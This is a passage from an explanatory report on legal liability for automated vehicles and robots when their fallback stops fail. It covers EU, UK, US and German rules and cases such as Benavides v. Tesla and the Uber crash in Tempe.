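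The maker's compliance with the standards does not bar her claim. Article 7 lists safety requirements as one circumstance among several, and Article 11 contains no general defence for compliance. This is sensible because a standard may be older than the product, and its requirement to stop may have been written with pavements in mind. Compliance is still useful evidence, particularly if the standard dealt with lost connections near railways and experts considered its solution safe.

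Article 11 protects a maker if the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements. Following a voluntary standard would probably not count, because the maker could have chosen another design. The defence would be more plausible if the maker had sold the robot in December 2026, when the old Machinery Directive still required machines to stop automatically on losing their radio link. The maker could then argue that the robot had to stop by law, though the cyclist could reply that no law required it to enter the crossing with a weak signal.

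The second possibility is that the robot breached a mandatory stop requirement because its maker never considered where it would stop. The Machinery Regulation does not allow a lost connection to lead to a hazardous situation. If the cyclist proves the breach, the court presumes a defect because the rule exists to prevent this kind of harm. A missing battery label would not create that presumption. The court also presumes that the defect caused the collision, because a collision is typical of a stop in a dangerous place. The maker might rebut the presumption of causation by showing that a wheel had jammed in the rail before the connection dropped. The cyclist would then have to look for a defect in the wheel.

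Articles 7 and 10 are in some tension here. Under Article 7, a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective, which seems to settle the matter, but Article 10 lets the maker rebut the presumption of defectiveness. One way to reconcile them is to let the maker show that the robot was as safe as the law required even though it broke a particular rule. Courts have not yet had to decide this.

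In the third case, the maker withholds its logs. If it does so despite a court order to disclose them, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The cyclist still has to establish causation. Article 10(3) helps her only where a defect "has been established", and it is unclear from the text whether a presumed defect is enough. If it is not, she can invoke the presumption for excessive difficulty.

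A maker that recorded no data has nothing to disclose, so it cannot break the disclosure duty in Article 9. But where the law requires a product to log its operation, under the preamble the missing logging equipment counts as a breach of a safety requirement, which leads to the same presumption of a defect. Without logs, the maker would also find it hard to prove that the wheel had jammed.

In each of these cases, if the robot was defective, the maker remains fully liable to the cyclist under Article 13, even if the mobile network operator or an attacker who jammed the signal contributed to the damage. A court may reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, for instance because she ducked under the barrier.

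### Faults that nobody could have discovered

The development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The preamble refers to the most advanced objective knowledge that was accessible, rather than what the manufacturer actually knew, so a small company cannot plead that it never read the research or could not afford the test.

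Suppose a new material in the robot's radio chip decays in a way no scientist has described. A robot fails on a crossing in 2028, a physicist explains the decay in 2029, and a second robot fails in 2030. The maker should have a defence for the first accident. Its defence for the second depends on which date counts, and Article 11 mentions both the time when the product went on the market and the period in which the maker controlled it. Recital 52 of the preamble mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a maker that can still send updates has to keep up with the science, but recital 59 mentions both. The stricter reading is better, because the maker could have told its robots to avoid crossings once the decay was known.

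The defence is unlikely to help with the original scenario. Since the robotaxis stopped in Wuhan in March 2026, any maker has been able to find out that vehicles may halt in dangerous places when they lose their connection. A neural network's mistakes are harder to classify. A particular error may have been impossible to predict, but engineers know that networks make errors on unfamiliar inputs. In a 2001 case about blood infected with hepatitis C, the High Court in London rejected the defence because the risk was known, even though no test could identify the infected bags. Courts that follow this reasoning would probably also reject the defence for most mistakes by learned software.

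Article 18 lets member states remove the defence, within limits. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products, and Hungary will limit it for medicines. A company could therefore be held liable in Finland in a case where the defence would protect it in Germany.

### Costs for companies and obstacles for claimants

Businesses worry mostly about the cost of rules that favour claimants. The law firm Freshfields warned in *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project* that "overly dramatic" changes to British law would burden companies and make the country less attractive for investment and innovation. The same concern applies to the directive, because a robot maker has to store its logs and test results for years, pay people to explain them to a court, and perhaps buy more insurance. The presumption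 for excessive difficulty also adds uncertainty, since courts have to decide case by case when proof is too hard. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for that threshold, which may conflict with the directive's ban on national variations.

Consumer groups see the law as overdue. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, lists the revision among its successes in *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products* and describes it as an update of the 1985 rules for today's market. The directive's reason for disclosure and presumptions is that manufacturers know far more about their products than injured people do. The directive also states that clearer rules will encourage companies to adopt new technology.

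Claimants have the stronger argument on disclosure. The cyclist cannot reconstruct the robot's decision without the maker's data, which the maker already needs to find out what went wrong. The directive also limits the burden on companies through rules on proportionality and trade secrets, and small software firms may agree with a manufacturer that it will not recover its losses from them. The concern about uncertainty is harder to dismiss because the uncertainty will last until higher courts have decided some cases. The Commission must evaluate the directive, including its costs and the availability of insurance, by December 2030, and until then neither side will have much evidence about its effects.

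### The United Kingdom

British law still follows the 1985 approach. Under Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. According to Bird & Bird's *Legal Alert*, the relevant factors include how the producer marketed the product, its instructions and warnings, and what people might reasonably do with it. Complying with regulations helps the producer's defence but does not guarantee that it will succeed. In 2016 the High Court treated compliance as strong evidence in the producer's favour when it rejected a claim over a fractured hip implant.

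The Act is less suited to the delivery robot case if an update caused the dangerous behaviour. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) explain that courts currently judge a defect at the time of supply. A robot that was safe when the maker sold it in 2027 does not become defective under the Act because an update in 2028 makes it stop on crossings. The cyclist could try to treat the update itself as the defective product, but it is uncertain whether the Act covers software sent over a network. If it does not, she would have to prove negligence.

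Northern Ireland is an exception because, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, it has to implement the EU directive by 9 December 2026 although it is outside the Union. The same update could therefore lead to strict liability in Belfast but not in Liverpool.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* quotes its concern that people have found it difficult to bring successful claims. In Law Commission's *Product liability*, the page for a consultation that runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, it provisionally proposes to:

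- treat software and AI systems as products, however the supplier delivers them;
- give courts a clearer framework for deciding what counts as a defect;
- introduce a rebuttable presumption of defect, and a way to share the risk, where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain;
- compensate people for lost or corrupted data.

The proposals resemble the EU directive, but the presumption appears narrower because it applies only to "exceptional evidential difficulties". The Commission would keep the existing defences, including the British version of the development-risk defence (often called the "state of the art" defence), and update them for digital products. The review covers whether the development-risk defence still makes sense for technology that changes after sale, according to Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU*.

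The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to change the law. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reported from the October budget that the government also plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. The government has not said whether it wants to let injured parties sue, impose new legal duties on software suppliers, or do both.

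## Product liability in the United States

American product liability law comes mainly from state courts, so it varies by state. Juries decide most disputed facts and the damages. If the delivery robot had stopped on a level crossing in Florida, the injured cyclist would probably claim a design defect, meaning that the design makes every robot of that model unsafe. She could also claim that the maker's warnings were inadequate, or that this particular robot differed from its design.

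### Two tests for a design defect

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in any way the maker could reasonably foresee. The test suits simple failures, such as a steering wheel that comes off. It is harder to apply to a delivery robot that loses its signal, because few people have a settled idea of what the robot should do. A maker's advertising can also raise consumers' expectations and so increase its liability.

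The risk-utility test compares the product with one the maker could have built. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out a widely used version in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under this version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the failure to use it made the product "not reasonably safe". The injured person usually needs an expert to describe the alternative. The maker can answer that the alternative would have cost too much, made the product less useful or created new dangers.

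States choose between these tests or combine them, and neither test requires the safest possible product. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court held that an injured person does not have to prove a reasonable alternative design. Plaintiffs there can rely on consumer expectations alone, though many still offer an alternative design because it helps persuade a jury.

### Pricing a missing fallback

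Suppose the cyclist's expert proposes a fallback that uses the robot's sensors to drive it clear of the tracks before it stops. The figures below are invented. They cover the robots' whole working life and are based on an average harm of $1.5 million per collision.

| | 10,000 robots | 2,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Expected collisions without the fallback | 2 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | $3.0 million | $0.6 million |
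| Harm the fallback prevents (80%) | $2.4 million | $0.48 million |
| New harm from robots that keep moving | $0.3 million | $0.06 million |
| Net reduction in harm | $2.1 million | $0.42 million |
| Cost ($1 million to develop, plus $50 per robot) | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |

For the larger fleet, the fallback prevents harm worth more than it costs, which supports a finding of defect. For the smaller fleet, it costs more than twice what it saves, although each robot is just as dangerous. The small maker's defence would weaken if the maker could buy the software from a supplier and avoid most of the development cost. If the missing feature were a run-time monitor, its cost would also include losses from the needless stops it causes.

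Juries do not have to compare costs and risks numerically, and they may dislike a company that has done so. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors after seeing an engineer's memo that put the cost of deaths in fuel fires at $2.40 per car. The judge later reduced the award. A careful comparison of costs and risks therefore creates evidence that could help or hurt the manufacturer in court.

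### What compliance and custom prove

Under section 4 of the *Restatement*, a product that breaks a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If a rule required robots to clear level crossings and the maker ignored it, the cyclist would not need to satisfy either test, though she would still have to prove that the breach caused her injury. The EU directive only presumes a defect in that situation and lets the maker rebut it. Under the same section of the *Restatement*, compliance is evidence in the maker's favour, but a jury can still find the product defective. Some states give compliance more weight. Florida, for example, presumes that a product is not defective if it met the government safety rules relevant to the accident, but the injured person can rebut this.

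Section 4 does not cover voluntary standards such as UL 4600, unless a law makes them binding. Either side can use these standards as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

Industry custom is also only evidence. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs that received them took shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Few tug owners supplied them at the time. The court still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and receivers were cheap, already on sale and plainly useful. The case concerned a tug owner's duties rather than a defective product, but lawyers often cite it when a company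 defends the lack of a safety device by pointing out that its competitors lacked one too.

### When federal rules displace state claims

A manufacturer may also argue pre-emption, meaning that federal law displaces the state claim. Federal vehicle safety law bars states from setting standards that differ from a federal standard on the same matter. But it also has a saving clause, which says that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law".

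In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the saving clause does not protect a claim that conflicts with the purpose of a federal rule. Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag. The Department of Transportation had given carmakers a choice of restraints so that they would introduce several kinds gradually and the public would accept them. State courts would have undermined that plan by requiring an airbag in every car of that period.

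*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) limited this reasoning. A passenger in an inner rear seat of a minivan died wearing a lap belt with no shoulder strap. A federal rule allowed either kind of belt in that seat, but the Court unanimously let the claim proceed because giving carmakers this choice was not an important aim of the rule. The department had not required shoulder belts there mainly because it thought they would cost too much for the benefit.

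No federal standard covers automated driving software, so a state claim over a missing fallback has little federal law to conflict with. A federal agency's decision not to regulate does not usually preempt such claims either. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a claim over a missing propeller guard even though the Coast Guard had decided not to require guards. If a future federal rule let carmakers choose whether a vehicle stops in its lane or on the shoulder, courts would have to decide whether that choice was essential to the rule, as in *Geier*, or merely permitted, as in *Williamson*.

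### The crash on Card Sound Road

A jury considered many of these arguments in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The case concerned Autopilot, which, despite its name, is a Level 2 driver-assistance system. It keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and act as the fallback at all times.

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, on 25 April 2019. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph (100 km/h). The car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake, and the car continued to steer.

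McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning. Autopilot disengaged with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the collision. At 62 mph the car covers about 46 m in that time, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have had about 4 m left to brake. The Tesla ran through the T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

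### The alleged defects

Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon claimed that Autopilot should not have worked on that road. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver. Card Sound Road had cross traffic, sharp curves and no central divider, so it was outside Autopilot's operational design domain. The car could identify the type of road from its satellite position, and Tesla's expert accepted that the company could have blocked Autopilot there, a restriction engineers call geofencing.

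They also claimed that the car monitored its driver poorly. It checked for hands by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. After three warnings it recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, but a driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. In three months McGee had 23 strikeouts, and it took 2.5 minutes on average to get Autopilot back. On the final drive the car had recorded one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

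Tesla pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that this did not show he was paying attention, because a person can hold the wheel while looking at the floor. Their expert Mary Cummings, a specialist in autonomous systems, said that a camera monitoring the driver's face would have worked better.

Finally, they claimed that the car should have braked or sounded an alarm once it detected the obstacles. Tesla replied that it had designed automatic braking to prevent collisions with vehicles ahead in the same lane, not with the side of a parked one.

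In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the design and warning claims go to trial but dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. Tesla had argued that neither SAE nor ISO recommended geofencing for Level 2 systems. Bloom answered that a product can meet industry standards and still be defective, citing a Florida decision that compliance "is merely evidence that a product was not defective". Her reasoning gives compliance with voluntary standards much the same weight as section 4 gives to compliance with regulations.

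Causation was harder to show, because the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign. But Florida law requires only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in causing the harm, even if it was not the main cause. Bloom found enough evidence that Autopilot had made McGee complacent to leave causation to the jury.

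### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million and assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who was not a party to the trial. Tesla owed $42.57 million of the compensatory damages because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own fault. The new EU rules would have made a manufacturer liable to the victims for the full amount. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. That brought Tesla's total to about $243 million, four times the $60 million settlement it had turned down before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

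Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

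The appeal could greatly change the amount Tesla owes even if the company remains liable. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied this limit to the whole $129 million in compensatory damages, but Tesla's supporters say it should apply only to the company's share. They add that the US Constitution may not allow punitive damages to exceed compensatory damages when the latter are large.

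| Possible outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| One-to-one limit | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |

Industry standards may help Tesla more with punitive damages than with liability. In *Tesla v. Banner*, decided in February 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to let a plaintiff seek punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, because the system was state of the art and met all industry and regulatory standards. Bloom declined to follow that decision because the plaintiffs in *Benavides* had more evidence. Their evidence included a 2017 recommendation that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were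 designed for. The recommendation came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

The two sides also fought over crash data. Lambert reports in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla (2025) said in its post-trial motion that the court had earlier rejected a claim of bad faith, and that evidence about the data had unfairly turned the jury against the company.

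### Features that most makers leave out

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups make the broadest objection to the verdict in their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that courts should not require features that an industry has not adopted. According to Tesla, more than 70 car models offered driver assistance in 2019, but only one, the Cadillac CT6, used geofencing, and only four monitored drivers with cameras. The Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so its maker had a particular reason to limit where the system worked. Tesla also says that no car on sale could have stopped in time at that speed with the driver pressing the accelerator.

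If almost no car had these features, an ordinary consumer could hardly have expected them. Florida law also requires juries to judge a product by the state of the art when it was made. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that jurors find this difficult, because a feature that was new a few years ago may since have become common. Some features also create new dangers, such as needless braking for objects outside the car's lane.

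The trade groups' best argument is that liability could discourage manufacturers from offering driver assistance, even if the technology prevents more crashes than it causes. The plaintiffs claimed that a car with Autopilot needs geofencing or a driver camera, but not that every car does. Tesla could therefore have reduced its liability by selling the car without driver assistance. The groups call this an "innovation tax" and say that engineers and regulators should decide which features a car needs.

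The plaintiffs answer that Tesla had written down where Autopilot was meant to work, could have enforced that limit, and had received the NTSB's recommendation two years before the crash. The remedy was available, like the radio receivers in *The T.J. Hooper*, and a company cannot excuse its failure to use a remedy by pointing to others that did not use it. The plaintiffs also deny asking for a perfect car, saying that Tesla "easily could have made a far less deadly one".

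They can also explain why a car with Autopilot needs more safeguards than one without it. Automation that usually works well encourages drivers to stop paying attention, so the maker must guard against a danger its own product creates. McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla had encouraged such beliefs, for instance with a video stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw that video, and he admitted knowing that the car could not drive itself. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought Autopilot meant the car could drive itself. This suggests that most consumers understood the limits, but 7% of hundreds of thousands of drivers would still be a large and foreseeable group.

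The plaintiffs' case is strongest on geofencing, because Tesla already had the map data and its manual told drivers not to use Autopilot on such roads. The counterargument is that a geofence would also have disabled Autopilot on roads where it might have prevented crashes, and neither side seems to have measured that effect. The plaintiffs' experts also cited Ford for restricting its system, but Ford's BlueCruise did not go on sale until 2021, so Tesla appears to be right that only one car had such a restriction in 2019. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, however, a court can find a company negligent for omitting a precaution that few others have adopted.

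The claim about driver monitoring is also fairly strong, since better cameras existed and a longer suspension would have required only a software change. Tesla has since introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who misuse the system. The claim about automatic braking is the weakest because the plaintiffs identified no car that could have stopped, and more sensitive braking would have caused more false alarms. This weakness could matter on appeal because Tesla argues that it is entitled to a new trial if even one of the theories that went to the jury lacked sufficient evidence.

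Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* calls the underlying question an old one: "how far must companies go to make their products foolproof?" A maker should not have to prevent every misuse, as the trade groups argue, but McGee's misuse was foreseeable because his car had recorded the same kind of inattention 23 times.

### Cars without a driver

Several of Tesla's defences would not be available to the maker of a driverless car. The maker could not blame an inattentive driver or rely on guidance that leaves the choice of road to the driver. Industry custom would also favour the injured person on geofencing, because robotaxi companies already restrict their cars to approved areas.

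The dispute would probably shift to the car's fallback behavior. If a car with working sensors stopped in a motorway lane and another vehicle hit it, the injured person could argue that pulling onto the shoulder was a reasonable alternative design. The maker could reply that pulling over is sometimes more dangerous, as it was when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise settled that case for a reported $8 million to $12 million. But the reasons for stopping in place after a collision do not apply to a car that has only lost its connection. A maker that uses the same response in both situations would have trouble defending it under the risk-utility test, because the alternative is mostly a software change.

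## Who is responsible when a safe stop fails

A lawsuit usually targets the maker, but several companies and people can contribute to a bad stop. Suppose a robotaxi's radar becomes unreliable in heavy rain, and its supplier says so in the data sheet. The software developer programmed the car to stop when this happens, and the carmaker did not fit a second radar. One evening, in heavy rain, the fleet operator sends the car over a bridge without a shoulder, where it stops in its lane. A remote assistant looking after 30 other cars takes four minutes to answer. The passenger opens a door into the traffic, and a van swerves and hits a cyclist.

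Each party in this chain can blame another. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, point out that a supplier's part can be safe for its expected use but create danger when it interacts with another safe part. In an ordinary car, the supplier and the maker must provide working brakes, and the driver must use them at the right moment. Automation moves the driver's duty into the product and may leave some duties unassigned, such as checking that children have fastened their seat belts.

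*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four meanings of responsibility. The assistant's slow answer on the bridge was one cause of the collision (causal responsibility), but providing enough staff was the operator's job (role responsibility). A court decides who has to pay or face punishment (legal responsibility), which may differ from who deserves blame (moral responsibility). The paper recommends working out the roles during development, when a company can still fill the gaps.

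### How the fallback assigns the duty

The choice of fallback largely determines who has to act when something goes wrong.

| Fallback | Who has to act | Who is likely to answer for a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The driver supervises at all times (Level 2) | The driver, often without warning | The driver, and the maker if it did too little to keep the driver attentive |
| The car asks a person to take over (Level 3) | The system, then the person | The maker before the handover, the person after it |
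| The car stops by itself (Level 4) | The system | The maker |
| The car stops and waits for remote staff | The system, then the staff | The maker for the stop, the operator for the wait |

A maker can therefore both save money on backup equipment and pass the duty to the customer. The law does not have to allow this. In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), law professor William Widen and engineer Philip Koopman note that a maker cannot rewrite criminal law in an owner's manual. Unless a statute provides otherwise, an American court could convict the user of a Level 3 car for a crash while the car was driving itself.

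Responsibility is harder to assign to remote staff because their jobs differ. A British paper for the UN working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes remote driving, in which a person controls the car, from remote assistance, in which the person only supplies information. It would be reasonable to hold a remote driver to a driver's duties. A remote assistant should be responsible for bad information, but delays like those in Waymo's San Francisco backlog are mainly the operator's responsibility. The paper also suggests rules for what a car should do when expected support does not arrive.

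### The British model

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility in advance. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The "user-in-charge" is a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not doing so. A licensed operator must oversee any journey without a user-in-charge. Using a driverless vehicle without an authorised system and a licensed operator will be a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to life if the vehicle kills someone.

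The user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. This immunity continues after the person takes control if the car caused the problem and the person then drove as a careful and competent driver would. Someone who gets control half a second before an unavoidable collision is therefore protected. The immunity does not cover offences that arise from the person's own condition, such as being drunk.

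The user's immunity normally ends when the car has demanded a takeover and the time allowed, called the transition period, has run out. But the car has to deal safely with a user who does not respond. If it fails to do so and an offence results, the user keeps the immunity. For example, if a user misses the demand and the car then stops across two lanes, the user would not be guilty of a driving offence for that stop, and the self-driving entity would have to answer to the regulator.

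A user who voluntarily leaves a badly placed car can lose the immunity for offences arising from its position. Someone who leaves a car on a motorway because it is too dangerous to stay inside could argue that they did not leave voluntarily.

Much of the Act is not yet in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* reports that most of the part on permits for passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. The government has postponed full operation from 2026 to late 2027, according to the encyclopedia entry *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

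### The German technical supervisor

German law has allowed vehicles without a driver in approved areas since July 2021. These vehicles must have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the driving system remotely and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly, because the vehicle must detect when it needs help. Once the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and take steps to protect traffic.

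The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, has to arrange this supervision. The keeper is also liable to injured people even when it is not at fault, and must buy insurance that covers the supervisor. If a car does have a driver, German law lets the driver look away while the system is driving, but the driver must take over without delay when the system signals them to or when the need is obvious. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) reports that the law firm Dentons sees Germany's division of liability between manufacturer, owner and driver as balanced and thinks other countries could learn from it.

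Britain gives the duty of oversight to a licensed company, while Germany gives specific tasks to an individual. The German rule makes clear who must act when one vehicle stops. But if 50 stop at once, one supervisor cannot contact all the passengers without delay, and it would be unfair to blame that person for the keeper's staffing.

### Approving the driving system separately

Under UN Regulation No. 185, authorities approve a vehicle together with its driving system. In October 2026 Britain presented a paper on approving the system as a "separate technical unit", as some other UN regulations already allow for parts such as lights. A software developer could then obtain one approval and sell the system to several carmakers. Authorities would not have to reassess it in full for each model, and the developer would have its own independent audit.

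The paper, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, also lists the difficulties: the requirements are hard to split, the companies may withhold information from each other, and it may be unclear who is legally responsible. In a safe stop, for example, the developer can choose the shoulder as the best place to stop, but whether the car gets there depends on the carmaker's brakes, steering and backup battery. The paper proposes that the developer and carmaker share requirements for safety management and that testers validate the system in actual vehicles. This seems necessary, because approving the software alone would give little assurance that the car can stop safely.

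The European Commission has separately proposed dividing design duties from operating duties, so that an operator would answer for matters such as staffing. None of this is settled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a new UN group is due to first meet on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. According to the National Transport Commission, Australia plans to avoid an unclear division of responsibility by granting approval only to an entity that a regulator has certified to take responsibility for the driving system.

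### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was supposed to watch the road and intervene, but had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it identified the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it applied a one-second braking delay that Uber had added because of false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two to one.

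The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver, Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, despite having had little control over what happened. Elish developed the idea from earlier cases, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Ryan and colleagues use a similar term, "liability sink".

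The Uber case supports only part of Elish's claim. Vasquez had real control, and the board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her job was to watch the road, so watching a show was a serious breach. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and Uber relied on one person to do it at night without adequate checks. The criminal case addressed the driver's failure but not the company's decisions. In JURIST, Widen and Koopman say that the decision to prosecute ignored this "automation complacency", although that complacency may have led to a lighter sentence. In a civil case, a jury can divide the blame, as the *Benavides* jury did between Tesla and the driver.

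### How much time is fair

A person who is allowed to read or watch a film while the car drives needs time to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton measured this with 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph, both with and without another task to do. Nothing dangerous was happening, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Claims Journal's *Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles* (2017). At 70 mph, a car covers about 800 m in 25.7 seconds.

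Other researchers recommended warning drivers at least six seconds before a hazard, according to Insurance Journal (2016). *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that in a complex situation a person can easily need tens of seconds to begin responding. The ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157 are therefore enough for many drivers but not all. Some failures give no warning, so the driver has to notice the problem. Safe-D (2021), a US university research programme, ran a simulator experiment on these "silent" failures.

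No fixed takeover time makes it fair to blame the user in every case. If the car hands over control just before an unavoidable crash, the user has no real chance to act. A fair rule would set a minimum takeover time, extend it in complex situations, and require the car to keep driving safely in the meantime. Even under such a rule, some users will respond too late. If a fleet makes 10,000 takeover requests a day and 2% of users need longer than the time allowed, the cars must handle the situation without the user 200 times a day, and blaming those users would not make the cars safer.

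Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes along these lines to the UN regulation in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car would stop any film it was showing, strengthen its warnings, and gradually reduce its control as the person took over. The person would have to be in a position to use the controls and show an appropriate response. If they did not do so in time, the car would cancel the handover and enter a mitigated risk condition.

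### The computer driver

Widen and Koopman want legislatures to create a legal "computer driver". If the car drove less carefully than an attentive and unimpaired human would in similar circumstances, the computer driver would be negligent and the manufacturer would pay. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, stresses that the computer driver should be compared with a reasonable driver, not an average one.

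The main advantage is that everyday claims become simpler. If a robotaxi runs a red light and dents a parked car, the car's owner only has to show what the robotaxi did. A product liability claim might require an expert to examine the software and propose a better design, which could cost far more than the repair. *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (Koopman, 2023) therefore treats product liability as a last resort.

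The standard also produces sensible results when a car stops. A car that stops on a ring road only because it lost its phone signal would be negligent, since a careful driver would keep driving. The proposal compares the car with an *unimpaired* driver, which suggests that a maker could not excuse a broken sensor by likening it to the sudden illness that can excuse a human driver. This is close to Bryant Walker Smith's view that one should judge a stop by what a working system could have achieved.

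*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) distinguishes four modes for cars that share the driving with a person: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. Rules for the transitions between these modes determine who has the main duty to avoid harm. Under the draft statute in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024), the human cannot be at fault as a matter of law for a period during a takeover. AutoVision News describes Koopman's version as a ten-second safe harbour. Given the takeover measurements, ten seconds should be a minimum.

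The human standard could be too lenient where a machine with sensors on every side should do better than a person. It also gives little guidance when a thousand cars stop at once, since human drivers don't fail together like that.

### Product liability, funds and insurance

Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) opposes a Missouri bill that would cover both product defects and negligent operation, calling special rules premature and unnecessary for safety. Existing law can adapt through court decisions, and a rule written now may not suit later technology. However, relying on the courts means that injured people have to pay for the lawsuits that clarify the law.

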